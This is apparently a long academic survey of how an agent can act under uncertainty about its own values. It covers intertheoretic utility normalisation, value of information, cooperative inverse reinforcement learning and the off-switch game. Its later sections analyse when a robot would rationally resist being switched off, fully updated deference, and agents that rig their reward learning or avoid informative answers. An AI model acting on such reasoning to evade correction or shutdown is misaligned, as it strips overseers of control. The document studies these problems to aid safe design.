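Stuart Armstrong worked on these rules with the same three philosophers and reached a different conclusion. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he assigns values to policies instead of outcomes, because the agent controls its policy. The value of a policy under a hypothesis is the expected utility of following it. He compares five rules and finds none clearly superior, but range normalisation, which he calls "min-max", has the best formal properties.

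He favoured "mean-max" on intuitive grounds. It scales utility functions so that the gap between a random policy and the best one is the same for each. Its main drawback is that it treats opposite tastes differently. For the values (1, 0, 0, 0), the gap between the mean and the maximum is 0.75. For the reverse, (−1, 0, 0, 0), the gap is 0.25, so the reversed function gets three times the weight.

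Armstrong's main objection to variance is that it is sensitive to irrelevant details. Suppose the agent will receive a proposal, and θ₂ assigns a value of 1 to accepting it and 0 to refusing it. There are two policies, and the variance of their values is 0.25. Now suppose the proposal may come in blue or black ink, with equal probability. There are now four policies, because the agent could accept in one colour and refuse in the other. Their values are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the variance falls to 0.125. If θ₁ depends only on a different decision, its variance stays the same, so θ₂ gains about 41% in weight relative to θ₁. The agent would have to know every irrelevant detail it might notice before it could set the scale.

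Comparing policies also makes the exchange rate depend on what the agent can do. Suppose θ₁ values only human lives and θ₂ only chickens. If the agent can save at most 10 people or 1,000 chickens, range normalisation makes a person under θ₁ worth 100 chickens under θ₂. If the agent then buys a farm and can save 10,000 chickens, a person becomes worth 1,000 chickens. Each chicken now counts for a tenth as much because the agent can save more of them.

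A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, argued for comparing outcomes because utility functions are about outcomes. The commenter wanted to leave out impossible outcomes, since otherwise someone could rig the result by adding ones that are extremely good or bad under one theory and nearly neutral under the other, like the 999,000 chickens. But the commenter also noted that an agent that doesn't yet know which outcomes are possible may need a scale that won't change when it finds out.

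In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong tried to avoid counting options. He imagined a "random dictator" policy, which picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and does whatever is best under it. He then divided each utility function by the difference between the values it gives to its own best policy and to the random dictator policy. Duplicate options don't affect this rule, but the rule counts probability twice. In the four-option example, the random dictator policy is worth 0.48 under θ₁ and 0.52 under θ₂, where the best policies are worth 1. The differences are 0.52 and 0.48, so A is worth 0.48/0.52 = 0.92 and B is worth 0.52/0.48 = 1.08. If the credences were 0.9 and 0.1, the more probable hypothesis would have 81 times as much weight as the other, instead of 9 times. Armstrong noticed this problem but had no satisfactory solution.

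One reader raised the further problem that the result depends on when the scale is set. Suppose someone gives some credence to total utilitarianism, the view that the total amount of wellbeing matters, and sets the scale while unsure how large the universe is. They will put nearly all their effort into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be much larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out to be much smaller. Armstrong considered setting a separate scale for each possible size, but total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones.

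### Effort, money and pain

After Garrabrant objected to using money, cousin_it proposed measuring value by effort, and ultimately by pleasure and pain. In *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, cousin_it argued that this differed from using chickens as the unit, because no one directly feels the number of dead chickens.

Armstrong replied that range normalisation could be seen as a formal version of measuring by effort, because it compares what an agent could achieve by devoting itself entirely to one goal. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), he describes range normalisation as the most someone would pay to take control of a decision from an enemy who wanted the worst result, and mean-max as what they would pay to take it from a random process. Variance doesn't fit this description because it depends on the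 square of the utility.

This link makes range normalisation easier to understand, but cousin_it proposed something slightly different. Range normalisation treats a lifetime spent saving people as equal to a lifetime spent saving chickens, however much either would achieve. In cousin_it's method, an agent asks how much discomfort it would accept to save one person if θ₁ were true, and how much to save one chicken if θ₂ were true. Buying a farm would not change either answer. But like any fixed unit, the discomfort must be equally bad under both hypotheses, as Inti's missed meal was.

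The method fails if one hypothesis gives the agent's own comfort almost no importance. Suppose saving a life is worth 100 hours of discomfort under θ₁ and a billion hours under θ₂. If we give an hour of discomfort the same value under both, θ₂ will dominate nearly every decision about lives, perhaps only because its supporters think a person's own comfort is trivial. Commenters on Armstrong's work discussed the same problem with fixing the value of a dollar. One suggested using a small share of everything the agent owns instead, so that the scale would depend less on any single good.

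### What axioms can prove

Perhaps we could avoid choosing a unit by starting from principles of rational preference. In the 1950s, John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining the preferences of different people, and we can apply the same mathematics to value hypotheses. Suppose that an agent's overall preferences between gambles satisfy the usual axioms, so that a utility function U represents them. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever they are equally good under every hypothesis. Then U must be a weighted sum of the candidate functions, plus a constant:

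U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + c.

The proof for two hypotheses is short. By the second assumption, U depends only on the pair of numbers (u₁, u₂). If we choose between two gambles at random, u₁, u₂ and U each become the average of their values for those gambles, weighted by the gambles' probabilities. Only a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂, plus a constant, behaves this way. If the agent also prefers one gamble to another whenever it is better under one hypothesis and no worse under the other, both weights are positive.

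This is a strong reason to use some weighted sum, but the theorem doesn't tell us what the weights are. We have to find them from the agent's preferences. Suppose that Garrabrant's agent thinks one human is worth exactly 1,000 chickens, all things considered. With a chicken as the unit, the weights must satisfy

w₁ + 1,000,000w₂ = 1,000 × (w₁ + w₂),

so w₁ is 1,000 times w₂. If the agent thinks a human is worth 2 chickens instead, w₁ must be about a million times w₂. Any figure between one and a million chickens corresponds to some pair of positive weights. The agent wanted a scale to help it choose between humans and chickens, but it has to make that choice before it can find the scale.

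Each weight is again a credence multiplied by a stake. Ordinary choices can't separate the credence from the stake, but Houlding's strange comparisons across hypotheses can. If the agent thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, the stakes are in the ratio 1,000 to 1.

The theorem is still useful to someone who has firm views about a few cases and wants to extend them consistently. Jacob Ross proposed in 2006 that we work back to a common scale from judgements about what it would be rational to do when morally uncertain. Tarsney objects in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that this does not explain why a unit under one theory equals a particular number of units under another. Someone confident about the cases may not need an explanation, but most people want a scale because they are not confident about them.

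The user owencb, commenting on *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017), another of Armstrong's attempts, suspected him of "getting something for nothing". Armstrong had turned a kind of uncertainty that nobody knew how to handle into one that people did, so owencb thought there must be a hidden assumption. In the theorem, the assumption is easy to find, since the agent must already have a complete set of overall preferences.

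### Functions with the same shape and different stakes

Range and variance normalisation use only the pattern of values in each function. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calls such rules "structural" and argues that none of them can be right about how theories compare. A structural rule allows only one exchange rate between any two functions, so a different rate that someone could reasonably believe in would refute it.

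In one example, a person is unsure whether animals matter morally. On the first theory, only humans matter. On the second, humans matter as much as they do on the first, and an animal matters half as much as a human.

| | Only humans matter | Animals matter too | Animals matter too, after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

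The first two columns show the natural comparison, in which 100 humans are worth 100 on both theories. Range normalisation scales down the second theory's values until its best outcome is also worth 100, which leaves the 100 humans worth only 20. Someone who comes to believe that animals matter would therefore have to conclude that humans matter less than they had thought.

The same thing happens in reverse to Meursault, who gradually loses his moral beliefs. He stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. He would naturally think that less and less is at stake. But under a structural rule, whatever he still values must become more important each time he gives something up, until he gives up the last thing and nothing has any value.

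Two utility functions can rank every option the same way but differ in how much is at stake. Ursula gives wrongful acts a badness of 10 and wrongful omissions a badness of 1, and then decides that they are equally bad. She may think that omissions are worse than she had realised, so both have a badness of 10, or that acts are less bad, so both have a badness of 1. These views rank all acts, omissions and gambles in the same way, but MacAskill and colleagues think they are different views. Ursula might be horrified by all the times she had let people die if she accepted the first, or blame killers less if she accepted the second.

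The difference would affect her decisions if she also gave some credence to a third theory. Giving 20% credence to the first view and 80% to the third theory would lead to the same choices as giving about 71% to the second view and 29% to the third theory, so no one could tell from her choices which combination she held. A decision theorist who thinks that utilities only summarise preferences would therefore deny that Ursula's two views differ. MacAskill and colleagues can point to her feelings and her reasons for changing her mind, but a sceptic could say that these are facts about Ursula, not about morality.

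The table about animals doesn't depend on that dispute. It is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a structural rule reveals how two theories compare, but less of one for someone who wants a rule only for cases where no better comparison exists. MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation for those cases.

### Using what the hypotheses share

We compared the two theories about animals by noticing that they agree about humans. Tarsney proposes using this kind of shared content to set the scale wherever it exists. His example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure is good and unsure whether beauty is good as well. She gives probability p to a theory on which only pleasure matters and 1 − p to a theory on which both do. He measures pleasure in "hedons". An "aestheton" is the amount of beauty that equals one hedon on the second theory. The expected value of an option is then

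hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons.

Suppose p is 0.6 and Clara can pay for either a funfair that would produce 15 hedons or a gallery that would produce 10 hedons and 20 aesthetons. The gallery is worth 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18, so she should choose it. A hedon has the same value on both theories, so she doesn't need a rule about ranges or variances.

Tarsney extends this to theories that have nothing in common. Suppose an agent gives some credence to each of three theories: that only pleasure matters, that only knowledge matters, and that both matter. The third theory contains an exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge. If pleasure is worth the same on the first and third theories, and knowledge is worth the same on the second and third, the agent can use that rate to compare the first two. The method works only if all the theories that include both goods agree on the rate. It also means that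 a theory the agent considers very unlikely can determine how two much more likely theories compare.

The method works only if the theories agree on how valuable the shared good is, and they can both count it as good without agreeing on that. In another version of the case, Clara accepts hedonism only if there are objective moral facts. If there are none, she thinks morality consists in pursuing whatever people happen to value, which includes pleasure. Both views then count pleasure as good, but for such different reasons that we can't assume a unit of pleasure is worth the same on each.

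Sometimes two theories can be matched in more than one way, so what they share doesn't fix a common scale. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose prioritarians count a benefit to a badly-off person twice as much as the same benefit to a well-off person, while utilitarians count the two equally. MacAskill and colleagues point out that we have no principled way to decide whether the two theories agree about the value of benefits to the well-off or to the badly-off.

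We can see the effect on someone who thinks the theories equally likely and can give 1 unit of benefit to a badly-off person or 1.4 units to a well-off one:

| | Badly-off person | Well-off person |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1 | 1.4 |
| Prioritarianism, if they agree about the well-off | 2 | 1.4 |
| Prioritarianism, if they agree about the badly-off | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average, if they agree about the well-off | 1.5 | 1.4 |
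| Average, if they agree about the badly-off | 1 | 1.05 |

The agent should help the badly-off person in the first case and the well-off person in the second.

Tarsney doesn't claim to have solved such cases. He thinks theories fall into "comparability classes", groups whose members share enough to be compared, and he accepts that these groups may not cover very much. Shared goods are only one basis for a group. Theories that absolutely forbid certain acts might share a rule for dealing with risk, such as obeying a prohibition whenever one thinks it more likely than not to apply.

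### When there is no exchange rate

Some philosophers think we can never compare moral theories, and others, including John Broome, think we almost never can. Their most general argument is that each theory's unit is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument would rule out even the comparison between the two theories about animals. They conclude that a theory must contain more than its ranking of gambles, such as an account of why things are valuable.

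However, they don't think every pair of theories is comparable. Beth is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but she is certain that if both do, no amount of one can be weighed against any amount of the other. Range and variance normalisation would each give her an exchange rate between the theory that only pleasure matters and the theory that only achievement does, but it would be strange to tell her that she must have one.

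Tarsney argues that such cases are no reason to give up averaging where a comparison is available. He would distinguish doubts that prevent comparison from doubts that do not, rather than moral doubts from factual ones. Clara can treat her doubt about beauty much as she would a doubt about the weather. Beth can list the enlarged states and give each a probability, but she can't put their utilities on one scale, so the expected utility formula gives her no answer when her theories conflict.

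An agent with only a rough idea of the exchange rate is in a better position than Beth. In Garrabrant's example, the choice depends on whether k₁/k₂ is above 1,000, so an agent that is confident the rate is between 10 and 100 should save the human without needing a more precise estimate. If the rate could be anywhere between 100 and 10,000, averaging won't settle the choice. The agent could then fall back on variance normalisation, as MacAskill and colleagues suggest, and accept that the result depends partly on which options it counts. It could also treat the choice as a bargain between the hypotheses, as Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant proposed in 2025, which doesn't require an exchange rate.

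## What changes when an agent can learn what it values?

An agent with no exchange rate between its value hypotheses may still be able to learn which one is true. Once Garrabrant's agent knows that a human is worth a million chickens, it has one utility function and no longer needs an exchange rate. In most of the examples so far, the agent chose once, using the evidence it already had, and averaging its possible utility functions often worked well enough, but averaging works badly when the agent can learn about its values before it chooses.

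### A free taste

Suppose a woman likes either apples or bananas but not both, and thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. The fruit she likes is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. She can take one piece of fruit, but the shopkeeper first offers her a small slice of each.

If she has replaced her hypotheses with an averaged utility function, an apple and a banana are each worth 0.5 to her. Tasting can't change these numbers, so the slices are worth nothing to her. But if she keeps the true hypothesis as a hidden fact, as in the enlarged-state formula, she can foresee that tasting the slices will let her choose the fruit she likes, whichever it is. Her expected utility is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, compared with 0.5 without tasting, so the taste is worth 0.5.

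She can still average, as long as she keeps the hypotheses and averages again with new probabilities after each piece of evidence.

Houlding adapts the standard measure of the value of information to agents with uncertain preferences. If X is what the agent might observe and A is any act open to it, the value of observing X is

E[max over A of E(u(A) | X)] − max over A of E(u(A)).

In the first term, the agent sees X before picking the best act, while in the second it picks without seeing X. For the woman, the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The difference can never be negative, because an agent that has seen X can always do what it would have done without seeing it.

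A free taste that tells her which fruit she prefers also removes the need for a common scale, since she gets the best outcome under each hypothesis whatever the exchange rate is. But she needs a common scale if she has to pay for the taste. Suppose she would otherwise take the apple. Paying for a taste makes her slightly worse off if she likes apples and much better off if she likes bananas, and she needs an exchange rate to weigh the loss against the gain.

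### Learning by buying

People often have to buy something to find out whether they like it. Suppose there are no free slices, but the shop also sells oranges, which the woman knows are worth 0.6 to her. If she is buying fruit for one day, she should choose an orange. If she is buying for two days, two oranges are worth 1.2. Starting with an apple is worth 1.5, made up of 0.5 on the first day and 1 on the second, because by then she will know which fruit she likes. She should therefore start with the apple, even though an orange is worth more on the first day.

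Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe purchases like this as an investment in information about one's own preferences. Houlding reports a test of the idea by Erdem and Keane, who studied three years of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they buy whatever seems best at the time. But the shoppers were also learning how well each detergent cleaned, so some of their uncertainty was about outcomes.

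One of Houlding's examples isolates doubt about values. A woman owns a machine that she knows works exactly half the time, but she doesn't know how much the breakdowns bother her. She might lose anything from 0.25 to 0.71 units of utility in each period with the old machine, and on average she expects to lose 0.51. A perfect replacement costs 1.5 in the first of three periods, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third.

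If she averages and never reconsiders, she should replace the machine at once and lose 1.5, since she would lose about 1.54 by keeping it throughout. But she can also keep it for one period, then replace it only if the breakdowns were worse than she expected. Her loss under this plan is about 1.43 on average (Houlding prints 1.42), so she should wait. The improvement is small because she has to live with the old machine while she waits, and she learns only whether her loss was above or below average.

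Houlding also examines how doubt about values affects the worth of learning ordinary facts. Suppose an apple and a banana are in two closed boxes, and the woman may take one box. If she knows which fruit she likes, learning what is in each box is worth 0.5. If she thinks it equally likely to be either fruit, learning what is in the boxes is worth nothing, since she wouldn't know which fruit to look for. Learning which fruit she likes is also worth nothing if the boxes stay closed. Learning both is worth 0.5.

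People don't always need to settle their values before looking for facts. In Houlding's example, a person may be indifferent between the two prizes or may strongly prefer one. If she is certain that she is indifferent, the contents of the boxes don't matter to her. The more she doubts that she is indifferent, the more it is worth finding out what the boxes contain.

### Rewards that the agent can't learn about

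Computer scientists have a precise result on when averaging is safe. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent's actions affect which state it moves to next, and it collects a reward in each state. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) considers a program that watches an expert act in such a process and infers which reward function the expert is probably pursuing. The program assigns a probability to each candidate reward function and must then choose how to act.

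Ramachandran and Amir prove that it should follow whatever policy is best for the mean reward function. A policy here assigns an action to each state. Under a fixed policy π, the agent can expect to spend a certain amount of time in each state s, which we can write as w(s), with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy is then the sum of w(s) × R(s) over the states, where R(s) is the reward. Since w(s) doesn't depend on the rewards, the expected value is

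Σ w(s) × E[R(s)],

and the policy that maximises this is the best one for the mean rewards.

The proof relies on two conditions. First, the rewards must not affect how the agent moves between states. This independence was missing when a shop owner guessed his customers' tastes. Second, the policy must depend only on the state, so the agent cannot learn more about the rewards along the way. The woman who tastes a slice of banana breaks the second condition, because her choice of fruit depends on what she learns from the taste.

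*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that AI researchers often ignore uncertainty about rewards because of results like this one. The paper objects that a machine working for people can nearly always learn more about what they want.

### A partner who knows the answer

The same group proposed a model for such machines in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a fixed parameter θ that the human knows and the robot doesn't. The robot's objective from the start is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that is. It shouldn't acquire her tastes, since a robot that sees someone wanting coffee should not want coffee itself.

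Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that we can turn this game into a decision problem for a single agent that can't observe the whole state. If there are |S| states of the world and |Θ| possible parameters, the new problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes each one as a pair of a world state and a reward parameter, which makes them the same as the enlarged states (s, θ). To follow the best joint plan, the robot only needs to remember one thing about the past, its current probabilities for θ.

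In their example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Without watching her, the robot would use the mean, θ = 1/2, and make 50 of each. These would be worth 50, while 90 of either would be worth only 45 on average. Now suppose she makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees her make two staples, the mean of θ falls to 1/6, and 90 staples are worth 75. The three cases are equally likely, so the expected value of the robot's work rises from 50 to about 67. The robot still acts on a mean reward function, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, but only after it has finished learning.

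The model also gives the woman a reason to teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If no one were watching, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if the robot sees her make two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If it sees her make one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her about 4 on the robot's.

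The problem is still hard to solve after we turn the unknown θ into a hidden state. The single agent has to choose a rule telling the human what to do under each possible θ, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible values. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 59,049 rules. *AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses a much larger case, in which an assistant in the video game Minecraft helps someone build a structure without being given the design. It trains a neural network to predict both the rewards and the person's next actions, and uses the predictions to plan. Assistants of this kind need a model of how people behave, because a person's actions are evidence about θ only if we know how she would act under each value.

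*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows how much learning depends on that model. In one case, a robot that expects a person simply to pursue her goal cannot raise its probability for that goal from b to more than 2b/(1 + b), so a probability of 0.5 can rise only to about 0.67. Bayes' rule gives this limit if her action is the only good one for that goal but one of two equally good ones for another. A robot that expects her to choose actions that reveal her goal can become almost certain after one step. The result holds for games in which she can signal any goal without loss to herself.

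### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* applies the same idea to whether a robot should let a person turn it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is unknown to it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her decide. Suppose the action is worth +2 or −1 to her with equal probability, and she knows which:

| | Worth +2 | Worth −1 | Expected value |
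|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Letting her decide is worth 0.5 more than the next best option, for the same reason that the free taste was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always chooses what is best for her, and does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that used an averaged utility function would miss this benefit, because it would value the action at 0.5 and treat the off switch only as something that might stop it from getting that value.

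*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) carries out the rewriting explicitly, using another idea of Harsanyi's: adding a chance move at the start, in which Nature picks the value of the action. The robot then knows all the rules of the game and is unsure only of what Nature picked.

The advantage depends on the person's choice being informative. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.25, and the robot should act at once. People are somewhere between this and perfect judgement. We can suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever value the action has. Letting her decide is then worth 1 − 1.5e, which is better than acting at once if e is below one third. A more confident robot has less patience with mistakes:

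| Robot's probability that the action is worth +2 | It should defer if she errs less often than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

This isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Later work has mostly confirmed this trade-off in more general settings. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot working for a person of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that an agent in a game with others is more willing to ask a human when it is more uncertain about the game, and less willing when it thinks the human is more irrational.

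Private information is a more serious complication. In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot should sometimes avoid being switched off, even by a perfectly rational person, because it may know something she doesn't. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the robot defer less often.

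### Fully updated deference

If a robot defers only because it can learn from the person's decision, it has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can. *Problem of fully updated deference*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this objection. Suppose the robot can question her until it knows whether its action is worth +2 or −1, and then act only if it is worth +2. This plan is worth 1 on average, while letting her decide is worth 1 − 1.5e, where e is the chance that she presses the wrong button. If questioning her has no drawbacks and she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot should question her and then ignore the switch.

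The objection also applies before the robot has learned anything. A robot that expects to find out what people want has a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can act on the answer later. Making some of the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help, because the robot would then average over whatever it couldn't learn and behave as if it had a single known utility function, as in Ramachandran and Amir's result.

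In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander explains the dispute with a robot that gives equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The robot starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off, which rules out blue paperclips. If the robot then guesses between the other two, it will be right half the time, and if it splits its effort evenly between them, it will get half of the possible value either way. Letting people switch it off is better if they would then achieve more than half of the possible value themselves. But it does better still to stay on, find out which of the two they want, and make that.

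Whether this is dangerous depends on what the robot will have learned by then. If people want one of the three things, they will get it, and no one needs the off switch. But if they want something that isn't on the list, the robot can't learn this, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. It will instead become confident of the least bad theory it has and treat any further protests as mistakes.

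Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied to Alexander that this could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to nearly everything people might want, which they should never do. If the designers excluded the right function but included one very close to it, people would still get nearly all the value available. He also argued that staying on to gather information is itself an action. A robot that isn't sure staying on is harmless, perhaps because it is blocking a railway line, should let people decide that too.

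Yudkowsky answered that the robot only has to expect that further evidence won't be worth collecting; it doesn't have to be certain of anything. He thinks any rule for learning human values that people can currently state would leave the robot with an average utility function far from what people want. A perfect rule would make the robot do the right thing, but it still wouldn't make the robot let people correct a mistake in the rule.

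Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Russell disagree mainly about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. I think Yudkowsky is right about what the value of information can and can't justify. The calculation in the off-switch game gives the robot a reason to use what the person knows, but it doesn't include her authority to stop the robot. Russell is right that a broad set of hypotheses makes an uncorrectable error less likely, but the enlarged decision problem has no state for "none of my hypotheses is true" unless we can say what each act would be worth in that state. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reaches a similar view. It notes that deference can fail if the robot can get the same information elsewhere, and cites Ryan Carey's result that a robot with the wrong prior about people's values or rationality may resist correction even within Hadfield-Menell's model.

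### Acts that decide which values are correct

In all these cases, as in Houlding's theory, the true hypothesis was already fixed and the agent could only discover it. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) pointed out that an agent that updates its values is also selecting its future values. If it can influence the evidence, it may prefer to end up with values that are easy to satisfy.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this precise. Its main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer determines which reward function is correct. Being a banker is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 for being a banker if the parent says "banker", but only 1 for being a doctor if the parent says "doctor".

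They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function depends only on which world the agent is in. If h is everything the agent has done and seen, and μ is a possible world, there must be fixed probabilities P(θ | μ) such that

P(θ | h) = Σ P(θ | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can then help it to find out which world it is in, but they can't affect which reward function is correct in that world. A process is unriggable if it meets a weaker condition, that the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable. The child's question can be any of these, depending on what she believes about her parents:

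| Child's beliefs | Chance of "banker" if she asks her mother | Chance of "banker" if she asks her father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

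With the beliefs in the first row, there is already a fact about which career is correct, and either parent can reveal it. With those in the last row, the parent she asks determines her reward function, and therefore which career is correct, so she should ask her mother.

The agent may even pay for this. Suppose that asking her mother costs 1 whichever reward function is correct:

| | If "banker" is correct | If "doctor" is correct |
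|---|---|---|
| Ask her mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask her father | 10 | 1 |

Asking her father is better in both columns. But asking her mother makes the first column correct, and asking her father makes the second correct, so she compares 9 with 1 and asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses an option that is worse in every column. For any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions leads the agent to do so.

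Adding a constant to every value under one hypothesis can change the best choice here, although such constants cancelled out in the earlier examples. If we add 20 to every value under "doctor", the child's preferences under each hypothesis stay the same, but asking her father is now worth 21, so she should ask him. An agent that can influence which utility function is correct therefore needs a common zero for its hypotheses as well as a common unit.

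The agent may also refuse to learn. Armstrong and colleagues trained a program on a small grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a parent on either side. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. Until the program asked a parent, it treated the two careers these objects represented as equally likely to be correct. In one version, the program knew that both parents would say "doctor", but it went straight for the money without asking. It valued this at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, and asking at less than 1. Unlike the woman offered a slice of banana, it had a reason to avoid free information, because the answer would have changed its goal rather than helped it reach the goal it had.

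An unriggable process can still have problems. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. The process is unriggable because the probability that the goal is a win for white is one half whether or not the program swaps. But swapping changes which side the program will be playing when it has that goal, and it swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

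Armstrong and colleagues also prove that we can redescribe any unriggable process as an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function, if we allow enough possible worlds. For the child in the middle row, the new hypotheses are odd. If both parents would say "banker", the correct reward function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. The rewriting preserves her choices, but it turns her doubt into uncertainty about hypotheses she never considered.

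A riggable process has no such redescription. We could still write a single function that assigns 10 to "asked her mother and became a banker" and 1 to "asked her father and became a doctor", and the child would choose as if she were maximising it. But this function rewards her for getting a convenient answer and leaves out what she was unsure about, which was the career she ought to have.

Their remedy is to make the hypothesis a fixed fact again, one the program's actions can't change. A program told to maximise whatever someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is whatever that person would have written had the program never been turned on. In the grid, they defined the correct career as the one the mother would name if the program went straight to her. When she would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a program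 with this goal went directly to the money and scored 9.9. The riggable program first walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5.

Someone has to choose the imagined circumstances, though, and a different choice can give a different answer. If the program had used the father as its reference, "doctor" would have been correct. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to settle these choices rigorously in advance, and that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. The person choosing between the violin and fencing has a harder problem, because if she had taken up neither, she might never have developed a taste for either.

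## Are there reasons of principle against treating values as facts?

The choice between the violin and fencing can affect which value hypothesis is true. Some philosophers object to treating values as facts even when the agent's acts have no such effect. David Lewis argued that, in Bayesian decision theory, the strength of a rational person's desires can't always match her beliefs about what is good. Others accept that people can be unsure about morality, but deny that they should treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather.

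### Lewis's proof

Lewis published his argument in 1988 and a simpler version in 1996. He used Jeffrey's theory, in which V(A), the utility of a proposition A, measures how much the agent would welcome the news that A is true. As Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain, his target was the thesis that for every A there is a proposition "A is good" such that any rational agent has

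V(A) = P(A is good),

with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If this "desire-as-belief" thesis were true, someone who was 70% sure that it would be good to help a stranger would want to help to degree 0.7. Her doubt about values would then be a doubt about one more proposition.

The proof also assumes "invariance", which means that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is. A's desirability is P(A is good) before the agent learns A and P(A is good | A) afterwards. By invariance these are equal, so "A is good" must be probabilistically independent of A. But an agent can receive evidence that destroys this independence.

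Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a shop will stop selling cheap eggs, and a 50% chance that stopping would be good. A friend she trusts completely then tells her that either the shop will stop or stopping would be good.

| | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The shop will stop, and that would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The shop will stop, and that would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
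| The shop won't stop, but stopping would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The shop won't stop, and stopping would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that stopping would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, but conditional on the shop stopping, it is still 1/2. If she now learns that the shop has stopped, the desire-as-belief thesis requires her desire for this to fall from 2/3 to 1/2, which contradicts invariance. The same contradiction arises whenever she is unsure both about A and about whether A is good. Learning "A or A is good" eliminates only cases in which A is false, so it raises P(A is good) and leaves P(A is good | A) unchanged.

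Graham Oddie thinks Lewis's 1988 argument fails, but he wrote that a sound version would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value. Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but think Oddie overstates what it shows.

### Which assumption to give up

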